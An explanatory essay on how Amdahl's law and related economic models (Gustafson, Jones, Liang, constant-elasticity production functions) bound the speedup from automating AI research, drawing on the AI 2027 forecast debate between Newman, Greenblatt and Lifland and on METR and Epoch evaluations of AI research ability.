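# Amdahl's law and the gap between the share of AI research that is automated and how much faster it goes

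## Amdahl's law applied to AI research

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole job can go. The rule also applies to AI companies, which now hand a growing part of their own research to AI systems. A laboratory that automates 90 percent of its research can go at most ten times faster, even if the automated work takes no time, because people still need as long as before for the other 10 percent. A laboratory can therefore automate a large share of its research and speed up only modestly, which matters to anyone who wants to use either the share automated or the speedup as a signal to slow AI development down.

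Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against engineers who had predicted for a decade that single computers were near their limit and that progress would have to come from connecting many processors to work on one problem. He pointed out that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed in production work went to what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to require doing one step at a time, so extra processors could not share the work. Amdahl thought a purpose-built machine might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Throughput could therefore rise five to seven times at most. (If 20 of every 100 units of time cannot be removed, the job can run at most five times faster.) He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by very nearly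 as much.

Amdahl's paper contains no equation. He did not regard the bottleneck as permanent. He noted that designers had overcome one obstacle after another, though it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next.

### The formula

If a research project takes people 100 hours and AI takes over the tasks that filled 90 of them, the automated share, p, is 0.9. This is the fraction of the work that AI now does, with each task weighted by the time it took people before. The human remainder, 1 − p, is the fraction people still do, here 0.1. The task speedup, s, is how many times faster AI does an automated task than a person did.

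If s is 10, the 90 hours shrink to 9. The 10 human hours stay as they were, and the project takes 19 hours instead of 100, which makes it 5.3 times faster. The same steps work for any values. Call the old time 1. The human part still takes 1 − p, the automated part takes p/s, and the speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With AI that works twice as fast as a person, the project takes 55 hours and S is 1.8. At a hundred times human speed, it takes 10.9 hours and S is 9.2. If the automated tasks took no time, the 10 hours of human work would remain and S would be 10. Going from s = 10 to s = 100 saves about eight hours, but any further increase in the AI's speed would save less than one hour.

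As s grows without limit the formula reduces to 1/(1 − p), so the human remainder alone fixes the ceiling.

| Automated share | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | No limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The last column rises steeply near the bottom. Going from 50 to 51 percent automated raises the maximum speedup from 2 to 2.04, while going from 98 to 99 percent raises it from 50 to 100. When p is high, small errors in measuring it therefore cause large errors in the forecast. A laboratory that estimates its automated share at 95 percent when it is really 97 will expect a maximum speedup of 20 when the true maximum is 33. The rise is this steep only if the AI is very fast. In the column for s = 2, going from 90 to 99 percent raises the speedup only from 1.82 to 1.98.

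### What fills the hours

Suppose a team wonders whether a language model learns faster if it is trained on easy texts before hard ones. The team first has to decide that the question is worth asking. Someone then designs a comparison, such as two small models that differ only in the order of their training texts, and writes the code for it. Computers run the training. The team has to judge whether any difference is noise and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger. A colleague reviews the code and the conclusion before the change goes into an expensive training run. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes much the same cycle, from formulating research questions and designing experiments to implementing, testing and refining new systems.

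AI took up some of these activities sooner than others, and coding was among the early ones. If coding had filled 40 of the 100 hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, then perfect and instantaneous coding would make the project only 1.7 times faster.

Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reported that as AI speeds up the production of code, reviewing it becomes the next bottleneck. The formula above leaves this out because it assumes that people spend no time on a task once AI has taken it over. Suppose instead that checking each automated task takes people 10 percent of the time the task used to take. For 90 hours of automated work, that is 9 hours of checking. Adding the 10 hours of work that was not automated brings the human time to 19 hours, so the maximum speedup falls from 10 to 5.3 even if the AI itself needs no time.

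If checking takes a tenth of the time a task originally took, the task speedup is capped at ten. The column for s = 10 in the table therefore also gives the limits with review: 6.9 at an automated share of 95 percent and 9.2 at 99. Even with every original task automated, the limit would be 10. The overall speedup no longer rises steeply as the automated share nears 100 percent, so a laboratory in this position gains more from faster checking than from automating the last few tasks.

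*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) adapts Amdahl's law to people who work with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Liang counts four kinds of human work: specifying what is wanted, dividing the task into pieces, verifying the output and correcting mistakes. In the model, all four grow in proportion to the size of the task, partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a chain of 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, so a person has to check its work along the way.

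In one of Liang's simulations, 10 percent of the decisions in a task are novel, meaning that the agent cannot guess what the person wants, but the human effort averages 0.38 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of spelling out one novel decision. The novel decisions account for 0.10 of that, verification for 0.05, and correcting the agent's mistakes for most of the rest. Liang chose these parameters rather than measuring them, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. Liang also grants that automated tests or formal proofs could remove nearly all the effort of verification where a clear standard of correctness exists. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly argues that AI that reliably checks its own output would reduce the need for human checks and widen the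 range of tasks worth handing over. People will probably be needed for longer to judge whether an experiment answered the question it was meant to answer, which is much harder to check than whether a data loader has a bug.

### Three different speeds

The S in Amdahl's formula is a ratio of human working times, so it measures labor uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' effective work, as if they did everything S times faster. Labor uplift is easily confused with two other quantities, both usually smaller. Research speedup is how much AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms and training methods when computing power is held fixed. The pace of capability progress is how fast models improve from research and added computing power together.

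Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through an example that shows how far apart the three can be. The example starts from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which is based on an independent evaluation organisation's inside look at one of the leading AI companies. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads it as showing that capability progress at Anthropic had been running at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. Cotra then asks how much faster the researchers must be working for that to happen.

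A model's capability depends on the quality of its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, algorithms must improve at more than twice the old rate to double the overall rate of progress. If each source used to supply half of the progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the doubling AI caused.

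Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labor combined with experiment compute, the computing power used to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that the research speedup is the square root of the labor uplift when experiment compute stays the same. A threefold research speedup then requires a ninefold labor uplift, and a twofold speedup requires a fourfold uplift. The same laboratory could truthfully describe itself as nine, three or two times faster.

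Under Amdahl's law, a ninefold labor uplift requires that humans still do no more than one ninth of the work, so the automated share must be at least 89 percent, and higher if the AI takes any noticeable time over its tasks. A fourfold uplift requires at least 75 percent. A laboratory that automated 90 percent of its work and got the full tenfold labor uplift would have a research speedup of about 3.2, and its models would improve only about twice as fast as before. These figures depend on Cotra's simple assumptions about how labor and computing power combine, and different weights would change them. As long as only labor gets the boost, the labor uplift would still be larger than the research speedup, which would be larger than the speedup in model improvement.

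### What the law assumes

Amdahl's law is, as Liang says, algebra on the definition of a serial fraction. Its result for AI research can therefore be wrong only if the description of research put into it is wrong.

Amdahl's formula calculates how much sooner a fixed project will be finished. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that hardly anyone uses a faster computer just to finish the same problem sooner. When scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked, got a larger machine, they ran a larger problem on it, with a finer grid or more time steps, and kept the running time about the same. The work that processors could share grew with the problem, while serial work such as loading the program did not. Gustafson reported results for three practical applications on a machine with 1,024 processors. Their serial part was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for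 which Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of roughly 110 to 200. Sandia obtained speedups of 1,016 for a simulation of unstable fluid flow, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,021 for stress in a beam, compared with the time a single processor would have needed for the enlarged problem.

The alternative, now called Gustafson's law, keeps the time fixed and lets the amount of work grow. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example still spends 100 hours per project, 10 of them on human tasks, and fills the other 90 with AI that works a hundred times faster than people did. It then does 10 + 90 × 100 = 9,010 hours' worth of work, measured by the time people would have taken, which is about 90 times as much as before. Amdahl's formula gives 9.2 for the same AI because it measures how many times faster the laboratory answers its original question, not how much more work it does in the same time.

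Which number matters depends on how valuable the extra work is. A finer grid almost automatically gives a physicist a better simulation. But if people still spend only 10 hours choosing questions, running 90 times as many experiments may produce far less than 90 times the value. Liang expects the gain to go mainly to routine problems and exploiting existing knowledge. Gustafson's result also requires the serial part to stay fixed as the problem grows, but human review grows with the amount of work. If checking still takes a tenth of the old time, it fills most of the 90 hours, and total work rises about eight times instead of 90.

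An experiment can hold the task fixed. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active human time to make a model fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. In ordinary work, however, researchers change what they do when part of it becomes faster, and the two ways of counting give different results again.

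Amdahl's law also assumes that a laboratory divides its effort among tasks in fixed proportions, and Jones's model shows how much this assumption matters. Jones treats Amdahl's law as one way of averaging the speeds of tasks, the harmonic mean, in which the slow ones dominate. Using that average, he calculates that AI of unlimited capability doing 90 percent of what human researchers now do could make progress up to 225 times faster. A factor of ten is the usual Amdahl limit for automating 90 percent of the work. Another factor of ten comes from letting the laboratory move its whole budget onto the human tasks that are left, so that each gets ten times the staff and runs ten times faster. The remaining factor of 2.25 comes from unlimited improvement in the machines the laboratory already used, which Jones assumes took up a third of its spending.

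Amdahl's formula assumes that each human task keeps its old speed, however many people automation frees to help with it. That is too strict for tasks like checking experiments, since ten reviewers can check ten experiments at once. It is about right for deciding which question to ask, which ten people do not do ten times faster than one. Cotra makes the general point that a team of ten gets less than ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person. The figure of 225 is best taken as an upper bound for research that divides perfectly among people, and 10 as the figure for research that does not divide at all.

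The formula also ignores substitution between kinds of work, such as running many small experiments instead of one carefully planned one. Where such substitution is possible, the formula's ceiling on speedup is too low.

Leaving out waiting time has the opposite effect and makes the limit too high. The 100 hours are all human work and include no time spent waiting for a computer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work. If the project also included 50 hours of training runs, with nothing useful for anyone to do meanwhile, it would shrink from 150 hours to 60 at best, and the limit would be 2.5 instead of 10.

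## The view that the human remainder limits the speedup

Under Amdahl's law, any share of AI research that people still have to do limits the overall speedup, and a larger share means a lower limit. Some observers expect enough human work to remain to rule out the biggest speedups in published forecasts. They think research involves so many different activities that AI will stay slow or unreliable at some of them long after it has mastered the others.

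In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), the software engineer Steve Newman made this argument against AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating code to superintelligence within a few years. The forecast behind the scenario has four milestones. A superhuman coder does any coding task that a company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, and a superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at it. Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecasters estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, by improving software alone, and how many times faster research would go with the AI available at each point. The last column of the table below adds the largest human remainder that Amdahl's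 law permits at that speed.

| Milestone reached | Research multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next one | Largest human remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3.4 years | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | 0.05% |

People alone would need well over a century for the whole path, so the forecast depends on the multipliers. A full-time researcher works about 2,000 hours a year. Speeding up that work 2,000-fold leaves at most one hour for everything people still do, even if AI does the rest instantly. If AI instead works 4,000 times as fast as a person, its work takes half an hour and people have the other half. A fifteen-minute weekly meeting, held fifty weeks a year, would take 12.5 hours and limit the speedup to 160-fold. These limits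 are generous because the forecast's multipliers are for research as a whole, so if a shortage of experiment compute also slows research, people have even less time.

### Deep and broad speedups

Newman distinguishes deep speedups, which are very large on a given task, from broad ones, which extend to many kinds of task. AI had already achieved depth by 2025, when it could write simple, stereotyped video games many times faster than a person. He expected breadth to be harder to achieve. Besides designing, running and analysing experiments, people at AI companies collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, use new models to get a feel for them, and carry out safety tests. The list may well grow, since teaching a model legal analysis or business planning could require separate data and experts. A commenter on the essay added physical work, such as replacing chips and cables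 that fail during a training run.

In the discussion below the essay, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work. Suppose AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and little or no help with the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1 percent of the work, so progress can go at most 100 times faster. AI would be better than people at 95 percent of the activities, but the speedup would still fall short of 2,000 by at least a factor of twenty.

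He had two reasons to expect such gaps. First, most measurements of AI's research ability came from benchmarks made of neatly packaged software tasks, and tasks that are easy to test are probably also easy to train on, so the measurements covered what AI did best. Second, a laboratory will struggle to improve its models quickly where nobody can readily judge the quality of an answer, however much of its other work it has automated.

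One commenter countered that human research has its own bottlenecks, and that AI might be exceptionally good at whatever people do worst. If one activity would take people 100 years and the others one year each, an AI that did the slow one a hundred times faster could finish within a couple of years, even if it were worse than people at some of the rest. Newman answered that AI research has no single bottleneck like this. That seems right for the present mix of coding, data work and evaluation, and nobody in the exchange named a candidate.

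The human remainder affects the forecast's multipliers more than its dates. Dividing the time humans alone would need for each step by the multiplier at its start gives about 1.8 years from superhuman coder to superintelligence. The same steps would take about 2.4 years if 1 percent of the work stayed human, which would cap every multiplier at 100, and 12 years if 10 percent did. The inputs are partly guesswork, and adding up median estimates is not strictly valid. Even so, a few activities that are hard to automate would rule out the 2,000-fold speedup but delay superintelligence by only some months. A decade's delay would require a remainder closer to a tenth of the work.

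### What the milestones already assume

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, replied in the comments on Newman's essay that the milestones already require the breadth he found missing. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including any task that would otherwise hold up the rest. If AI is still useless at ten important activities, the company has not reached the milestone, and the multiplier of 25 does not apply yet.

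Greenblatt argued that such an AI would also exist in many copies and run perhaps 30 times faster than a person. It would still finish a task about 30 times faster even if it were only as good as people at that task and extra copies did not help. Greenblatt compared this to pure mathematics, which needs hardly any computing power. If there were vast numbers of copies of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster, Greenblatt argued, mathematics would surely progress more than a thousand times faster, however varied the work may be. Once AI can do everything, only something other than labor can hold research back, and Greenblatt thought computing power was the serious candidate.

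Lifland allowed that a superhuman AI researcher might be slightly worse than people at a few activities. The definition covers everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies do to make AI better at research, though Lifland preferred to treat data collection separately. It therefore doesn't fully answer Newman's objection, which included data collection as an example. Greenblatt also made an exception for data acquired from people, but did not expect AI companies to need it in the end.

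Newman conceded that his statements about Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He had been startled to learn that Greenblatt expected a superhuman AI researcher to be better than people at basically everything except vision. Greenblatt suggested that Newman really doubted either that companies could get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher as soon as the forecast predicted, or that a superhuman coder would speed up research as much as the forecast assumed. Newman agreed that this described his objection fairly well. Greenblatt himself thought the forecast's multipliers were too high and its estimates of the time humans alone would need were somewhat too long, and he expected somewhat slower progress overall.

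How long AI's abilities will stay uneven remains in dispute. Lifland expected them to even out fairly soon. Coding projects that take people months often have vague goals and offer few intermediate results that a computer can check. He argued that AI that can handle such projects has probably learned to handle other vague work too. He also thought that research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing, carries over from one field to another. Newman expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments well before it became good at choosing them. In the meantime, he wrote, even a large number of very fast AIs might not be worth much if they chose experiments badly.

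Amdahl's law therefore still applies before AI reaches the later milestones. Greenblatt accepted this for the superhuman coder but doubted that it would change the outcome much. The forecasters define a superhuman coder as an AI that does coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. If coding used to fill half of the research hours and people still do everything else, research labor becomes 1.9 times as productive. A fivefold gain would require coding to have filled 83 percent of the hours. If it filled less, better-chosen experiments would have to make up the difference, and the forecasters believe they can.

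### Jones's three determinants

Newman's argument does not settle how much breadth matters compared with depth. Jones calculates this for a laboratory that spends a fixed budget as effectively as it can. In his model, the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines do (breadth), how productive they are at those tasks (depth), and how strongly slow tasks hold back fast ones.

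The parameter θ (theta) sets how the results of different tasks are averaged into progress, which determines how strong these bottlenecks are. At θ = 1 the average is an ordinary one, so very good work on one task makes up for poor work on another. The lower θ is, the more the weakest results dominate. θ also fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At θ = −1 the average is the harmonic mean, which Jones identifies with Amdahl's law, and σ is 0.5.

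Leaving out a factor for how hard further discoveries have become, his main equation is

rate of progress ∝ D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", D is the research budget, and γ is the share of tasks that machines do. A unit of machine work costs μ/M, the price of machine time divided by machine productivity, and a unit of human work costs w/H, the wage divided by human productivity. As machines improve without limit, μ/M goes to zero and the first term in the bracket disappears. The second term stays because people still do the share 1 − γ at the same cost. It limits progress in the same way as the human remainder in Amdahl's formula.

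At θ = −1, b is one half and the whole bracket is squared. With unlimited AI, halving the share of human tasks quadruples the ceiling instead of doubling it, because the laboratory also moves its money to the remaining tasks. In Jones's numerical examples, machines initially do half of all tasks and account for a third of the spending. If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks and becomes infinitely productive, progress is at most four times faster.

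For progress to be ten times faster, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks, even if its productivity is unlimited. If it takes over 60 percent of them, machines need to become about 100 times as productive as before, and if it takes over 80 percent, only about ten times. Automating more tasks therefore greatly reduces the productivity gain needed but doesn't eliminate it. If machines took over every human task but stayed only as productive as today's machines are on average, progress would be only 2.25 times faster.

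The human remainder limits the speedup much less in Jones's model than in Amdahl's formula. With the same starting values, a 2,000-fold speedup is possible in Jones's model while people still do about 3.4 percent of their current tasks, compared with 0.05 percent of the work in Amdahl's formula. The difference comes mostly from Jones's assumption that staff freed by automation can speed up the remaining human tasks.

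Some evidence supports the value θ = −1. In 2019, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found that it was negative in every field and close to −1 in the median one. Their estimates come from differences among human researchers, so applying them to AI assumes that a weak machine holds back a project much as a weak colleague does.

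Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists have not learned about the economy nearly that much faster. Similarly, AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, greatly sped up one important step in drug design without speeding up the rest much. Both examples support the view that even a very large speedup in one task does little by itself to speed up a whole field. They are weaker evidence about AI that does most tasks, and Jones thinks superintelligence could make progress enormously faster in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. AI research is partly software design, but it also depends on experiments, so it probably lies somewhere between software design and drug development.

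### Novel decisions as the remainder

Jones takes the share of human tasks as given. Liang's *Novelty Bottleneck* offers a reason why some of them would stay human even as AI improves. It replaces the human remainder in Amdahl's formula, 1 − p, with ν (nu), the share of decisions that are novel, meaning that the AI cannot predict what a person wants. If a tenth of the decisions are novel and AI makes the others instantly, the project goes at most ten times faster. This limit holds only if novel and routine decisions used to take people equally long. If each novel decision took three times as long as a routine one, that tenth would take up a quarter of the hours, and the project could go at most four times faster.

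Liang uses the model to explain a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If about 90 percent of scientific work is routine and 10 percent is insight, the speedup is limited to tenfold, which would compress the century into ten years. The fit is weak evidence, since Liang assumed the 90 percent instead of measuring it. Liang also claims that each insight depends on understanding the last, so adding people does not produce insights faster. If that is right, a laboratory cannot speed up the remaining human work by moving freed staff to it, and much of the extra room for speedup in Jones's model disappears.

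Adding the three other kinds of human work that Liang counts gives

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where H is human effort, E is the number of decisions, and the three c's are the average effort per decision of verification, correction and decomposition. As long as any of the four terms is above zero, a project twice as large takes people twice as much effort. In simulations with 30 percent novel decisions, a much more capable agent cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but doubling the project still doubled the effort. Liang calls the absence of any middle ground, in which effort grows more slowly than the project, the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

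Coordination among people slows a project further. In Liang's model of a team with 5,000 decisions to make, AI that raises each person's output tenfold shrinks the best team size from 100 people to 18. The project then takes 55 units of time instead of 100, which is only 1.8 times as fast. People still have to agree with one another and fit a larger volume of work together. Automatic checks help much more. When 30 percent of decisions are novel, human effort falls from 0.37 units per decision if a computer can check nothing to 0.08 if it can check everything. These figures, too, depend on parameters that Liang chose.

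The model's most doubtful assumption is that novel decisions have to go to a person. An agent that learned a person's aims while working would meet fewer novel decisions over time, and human effort could then grow far more slowly than the project. In March 2026 Liang knew of no system that learned in this way, but considered it the most likely way for the model to fail. People may also need to say very little if they can state a goal once and a computer can measure success, as in Liang's examples of chip design and AlphaFold. Some AI research is like this, such as making a training script run faster, but deciding which abilities a new model should have is not. A chain of insights is also limited to human speed only as long as people have to supply some of them. By Liang's own estimate, an AI that thought a hundred times faster than a researcher could work through a year's worth of insights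 in a few days.

### What AI still fails at

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested which parts of research still need people by giving AI models its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help. The best models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

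Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Faster coding would not have prevented the mistake, and a laboratory that acted on the finding would have followed a false lead in its next experiments.

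*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in a November round met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In 2025, Newman had pointed to such a gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness.

In the October round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements on average. That score does not measure the automated share. Hong and colleagues warn that a model with this score has not necessarily done 65 percent of the work, because it may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected the output or sent it back for revision, so a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes. A flawed draft can save time, though, and a test that forbids human help does not capture that. Epoch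 studies AI but does not train leading models, so its tasks resemble only part of an AI company's work.

The evidence is still most useful on the point where Newman and Lifland disagreed. In late 2026, AI was much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing and interpreting them, as Newman had expected. But that boundary is moving. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

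## The view that researchers can work around what stays human

Amdahl's law gives the right limit only if a laboratory needs the same mix of work after automation as before. If running and checking experiments used to take half of the hours behind each advance, the law implies that the next advance will need just as many experiments, run and checked in the same way. Some forecasters doubt that the mix will stay the same, because they expect researchers to change their methods once part of the work becomes fast, and so to need less of the work that stays slow.

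### Choosing better experiments

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement to AI 2027 that Newman was criticising, describes a hypothetical AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. In this example, carrying out experiments takes half of the researchers' time, and AI does not speed it up. Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to a factor of two, but Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research could still go more than twice as fast if the AI chose much better experiments.

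Their argument works because progress depends on how much a team learns from each experiment as well as on how long the experiment takes. Suppose a team spends 50 hours choosing an experiment and 50 hours carrying it out. If AI makes the choice instantly, the team can complete two experiments in 100 hours instead of one. If it also learns three times as much from each experiment, it learns six times as much in that time, although people still spend 50 hours on every experiment.

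How far this can go depends on how badly people choose experiments now. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes research at AI companies as very hit-and-miss, even for the staff with the best research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times when counting research taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least a thousand times better than the best people, partly because they see no sign that returns diminish near the top of the human range. Guesses from eight friends are weak evidence about differences among people, and almost no evidence about how far AI could surpass the best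 of them.

The example also depends on AI learning to choose experiments before it learns to carry them out, which is unlikely. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves think that carrying out experiments is easier to automate, because code is plentiful as training data and easier to evaluate. Epoch's tests in late 2026 found the same order. The example therefore shows that Amdahl's limit can fail, but its AI has the opposite strengths from the AI that laboratories have.

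The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later version of the forecast, predicts smaller speedups before coding is fully automated than the original did. In this model, further progress in coding matters less as experiment compute runs short, and the fastest scenarios depend mainly on improvements in research taste.

### Replacing scarce work with cheap work

Until AI chooses experiments well, a laboratory can still use the work AI does quickly to reduce the amount of work AI cannot do. This argument came up on the forum LessWrong in a discussion of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about how to interpret Anthropic's reports of productivity gains. One commenter argued that a company's speed is limited by its next bottleneck, so most employees could become four times as productive without the company moving much faster.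 Another replied that this reasoning can understate the gain, because enough of the fast work can partly replace the slow work, and some of the slow work may have been useful but not necessary.

In software testing, for example, a team that writes its tests by hand has time for only a few and relies on careful review to catch the errors those tests miss. If tests take almost no effort to write, the team can write thousands and review less. The extra tests reduce how much of a reviewer's judgment each change needs, though they don't replace it entirely.

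Kokotajlo and Lifland use similar reasoning to justify the fivefold speedup they forecast for a superhuman coder. They assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster, but that the time spent waiting for experiments and discussing the results shrinks little. Most of the gain comes from getting more out of experiment compute.

Companies now divide their computing power among several teams, since a team cannot keep all the chips busy while it is writing code. The forecasters estimate that giving the best team all of the computing power instead of a fifth would make it only about 1.5 times faster today. With near-instant coding, each experiment could start soon after the last one ended, and the same team might go five times faster. They guess that being able to concentrate computing power this way would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They also guess at factors of 1.2 to 2 from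 running smaller experiments, 1.2 to 2 from wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs, and 1.1 to 1.5 from testing more in each experiment. They reduce the total by up to a fifth because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Multiplying these estimates gives a speedup of about 5.8, which they round down to 5.

### Newman's answer

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman responded that the experiment-selection example treats progress as the product of two factors, how fast experiments run and how well they are chosen. If progress worked like that, AI would only have to improve one of them. But he wrote that research consists of many different activities, and that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each. He granted that excellent choices could make up for some slowness elsewhere, but did not expect this to work for every bottleneck.

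Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures partly support him. When they extended their method of multiplying separate gains to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a speedup of 417. They thought this was too high and forecast 25 instead, based on surveys. In one of those surveys, five current and former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Asked directly, they expected progress to go about five times faster on average, but the gains they estimated for separate improvements, such as better debugging and smaller experiments, multiplied to about 14. The separate gains probably overlap. For example, catching a bug before a run saves less computing power if the run is already small.

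In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman responded to a commenter who asked him to imagine an AI company with only 300 employees, all of them mediocre and working 100 times more slowly than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI with the same computing power, so a company with far more researchers, who were also better and faster, should progress much more quickly. Newman found this helpful but returned to his doubt about the many other activities that go into improving a model.

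The forecasters' side answered that research taste multiplies progress without depending on many separate activities. That is a good reason to expect large gains from better taste, but the activities Newman had in mind would remain.

### The elasticity formula

Economists can describe positions between these two with a standard tool, the constant-elasticity production function, which calculates output from the amounts of two kinds of work. Its main parameter, as in Jones's model, is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, likens work that is hard to replace to left and right shoes, and work that is easy to replace to butter and margarine. For shoes, σ is zero because extra left shoes are useless without right ones, while for butter and margarine it is very large because one can replace the other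 almost perfectly.

To apply the function to research, let x be the amount of work done on the automated tasks and y the amount done on the human ones, each as a multiple of what it was before AI. Research output is then

Y = [p·x^ρ + (1 − p)·y^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Before automation, x, y and Y all equal 1. Now AI makes the automated tasks s times faster, and the laboratory divides its hours between the two kinds of work so as to get the most output. It keeps moving hours until one more hour would add the same amount on either side. For this function, that happens when

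x = s^σ · y

The total number of hours has not changed. As a fraction of that total, the automated tasks take p·x/s and the human tasks take (1 − p)·y, so

p·x/s + (1 − p)·y = 1

Replacing x by s^σ · y gives y = 1/[(1 − p) + p·s^(σ−1)]. Putting x and y back into the production function gives the labor uplift:

U = [(1 − p) + p·s^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Kwa uses the same formula with coding as the automated work and everything else researchers do as the human work.

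At σ = 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s), which is Amdahl's law. The formula is undefined at σ = 1 because the last exponent divides by zero, but the uplift approaches s^p as σ approaches 1. In that limit, the production function becomes x^p · y^(1−p), a product of the two kinds of work. In this model, Newman's objection that progress is not a product is equivalent to the claim that σ is below 1.

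The table shows the labor uplift when AI does 90 percent of the work.

| Task speedup | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 10 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| s = 100 | 9.2 | 27.7 | 63 |
| No limit on s | 10 | 100 | unbounded |

If AI is ten times as fast as people, substitution raises the uplift by at most half. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the uplift at σ = 1 is seven times what it would be under Amdahl's law. For any σ below 1, the uplift cannot exceed Amdahl's limit, 1/(1 − p), raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). If Amdahl's limit is 10, this ceiling is 100 at σ = 0.5 and 10,000 at σ = 0.75, so a modest error in σ can matter more than a large error in the automated share.

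### Moving people to the work that is left

Part of the uplift comes from people spending their freed hours on the human tasks. In the middle of the table, where σ = 0.5 and s = 100, human tasks rise from 10 to 53 of every 100 hours, so the laboratory does 5.3 times as much of this work. The other 47 hours go to automated tasks, which produce about 53 times as much as before. If the laboratory had kept spending 90 hours on automated tasks and 10 on human ones, the uplift would have been only 9.2.

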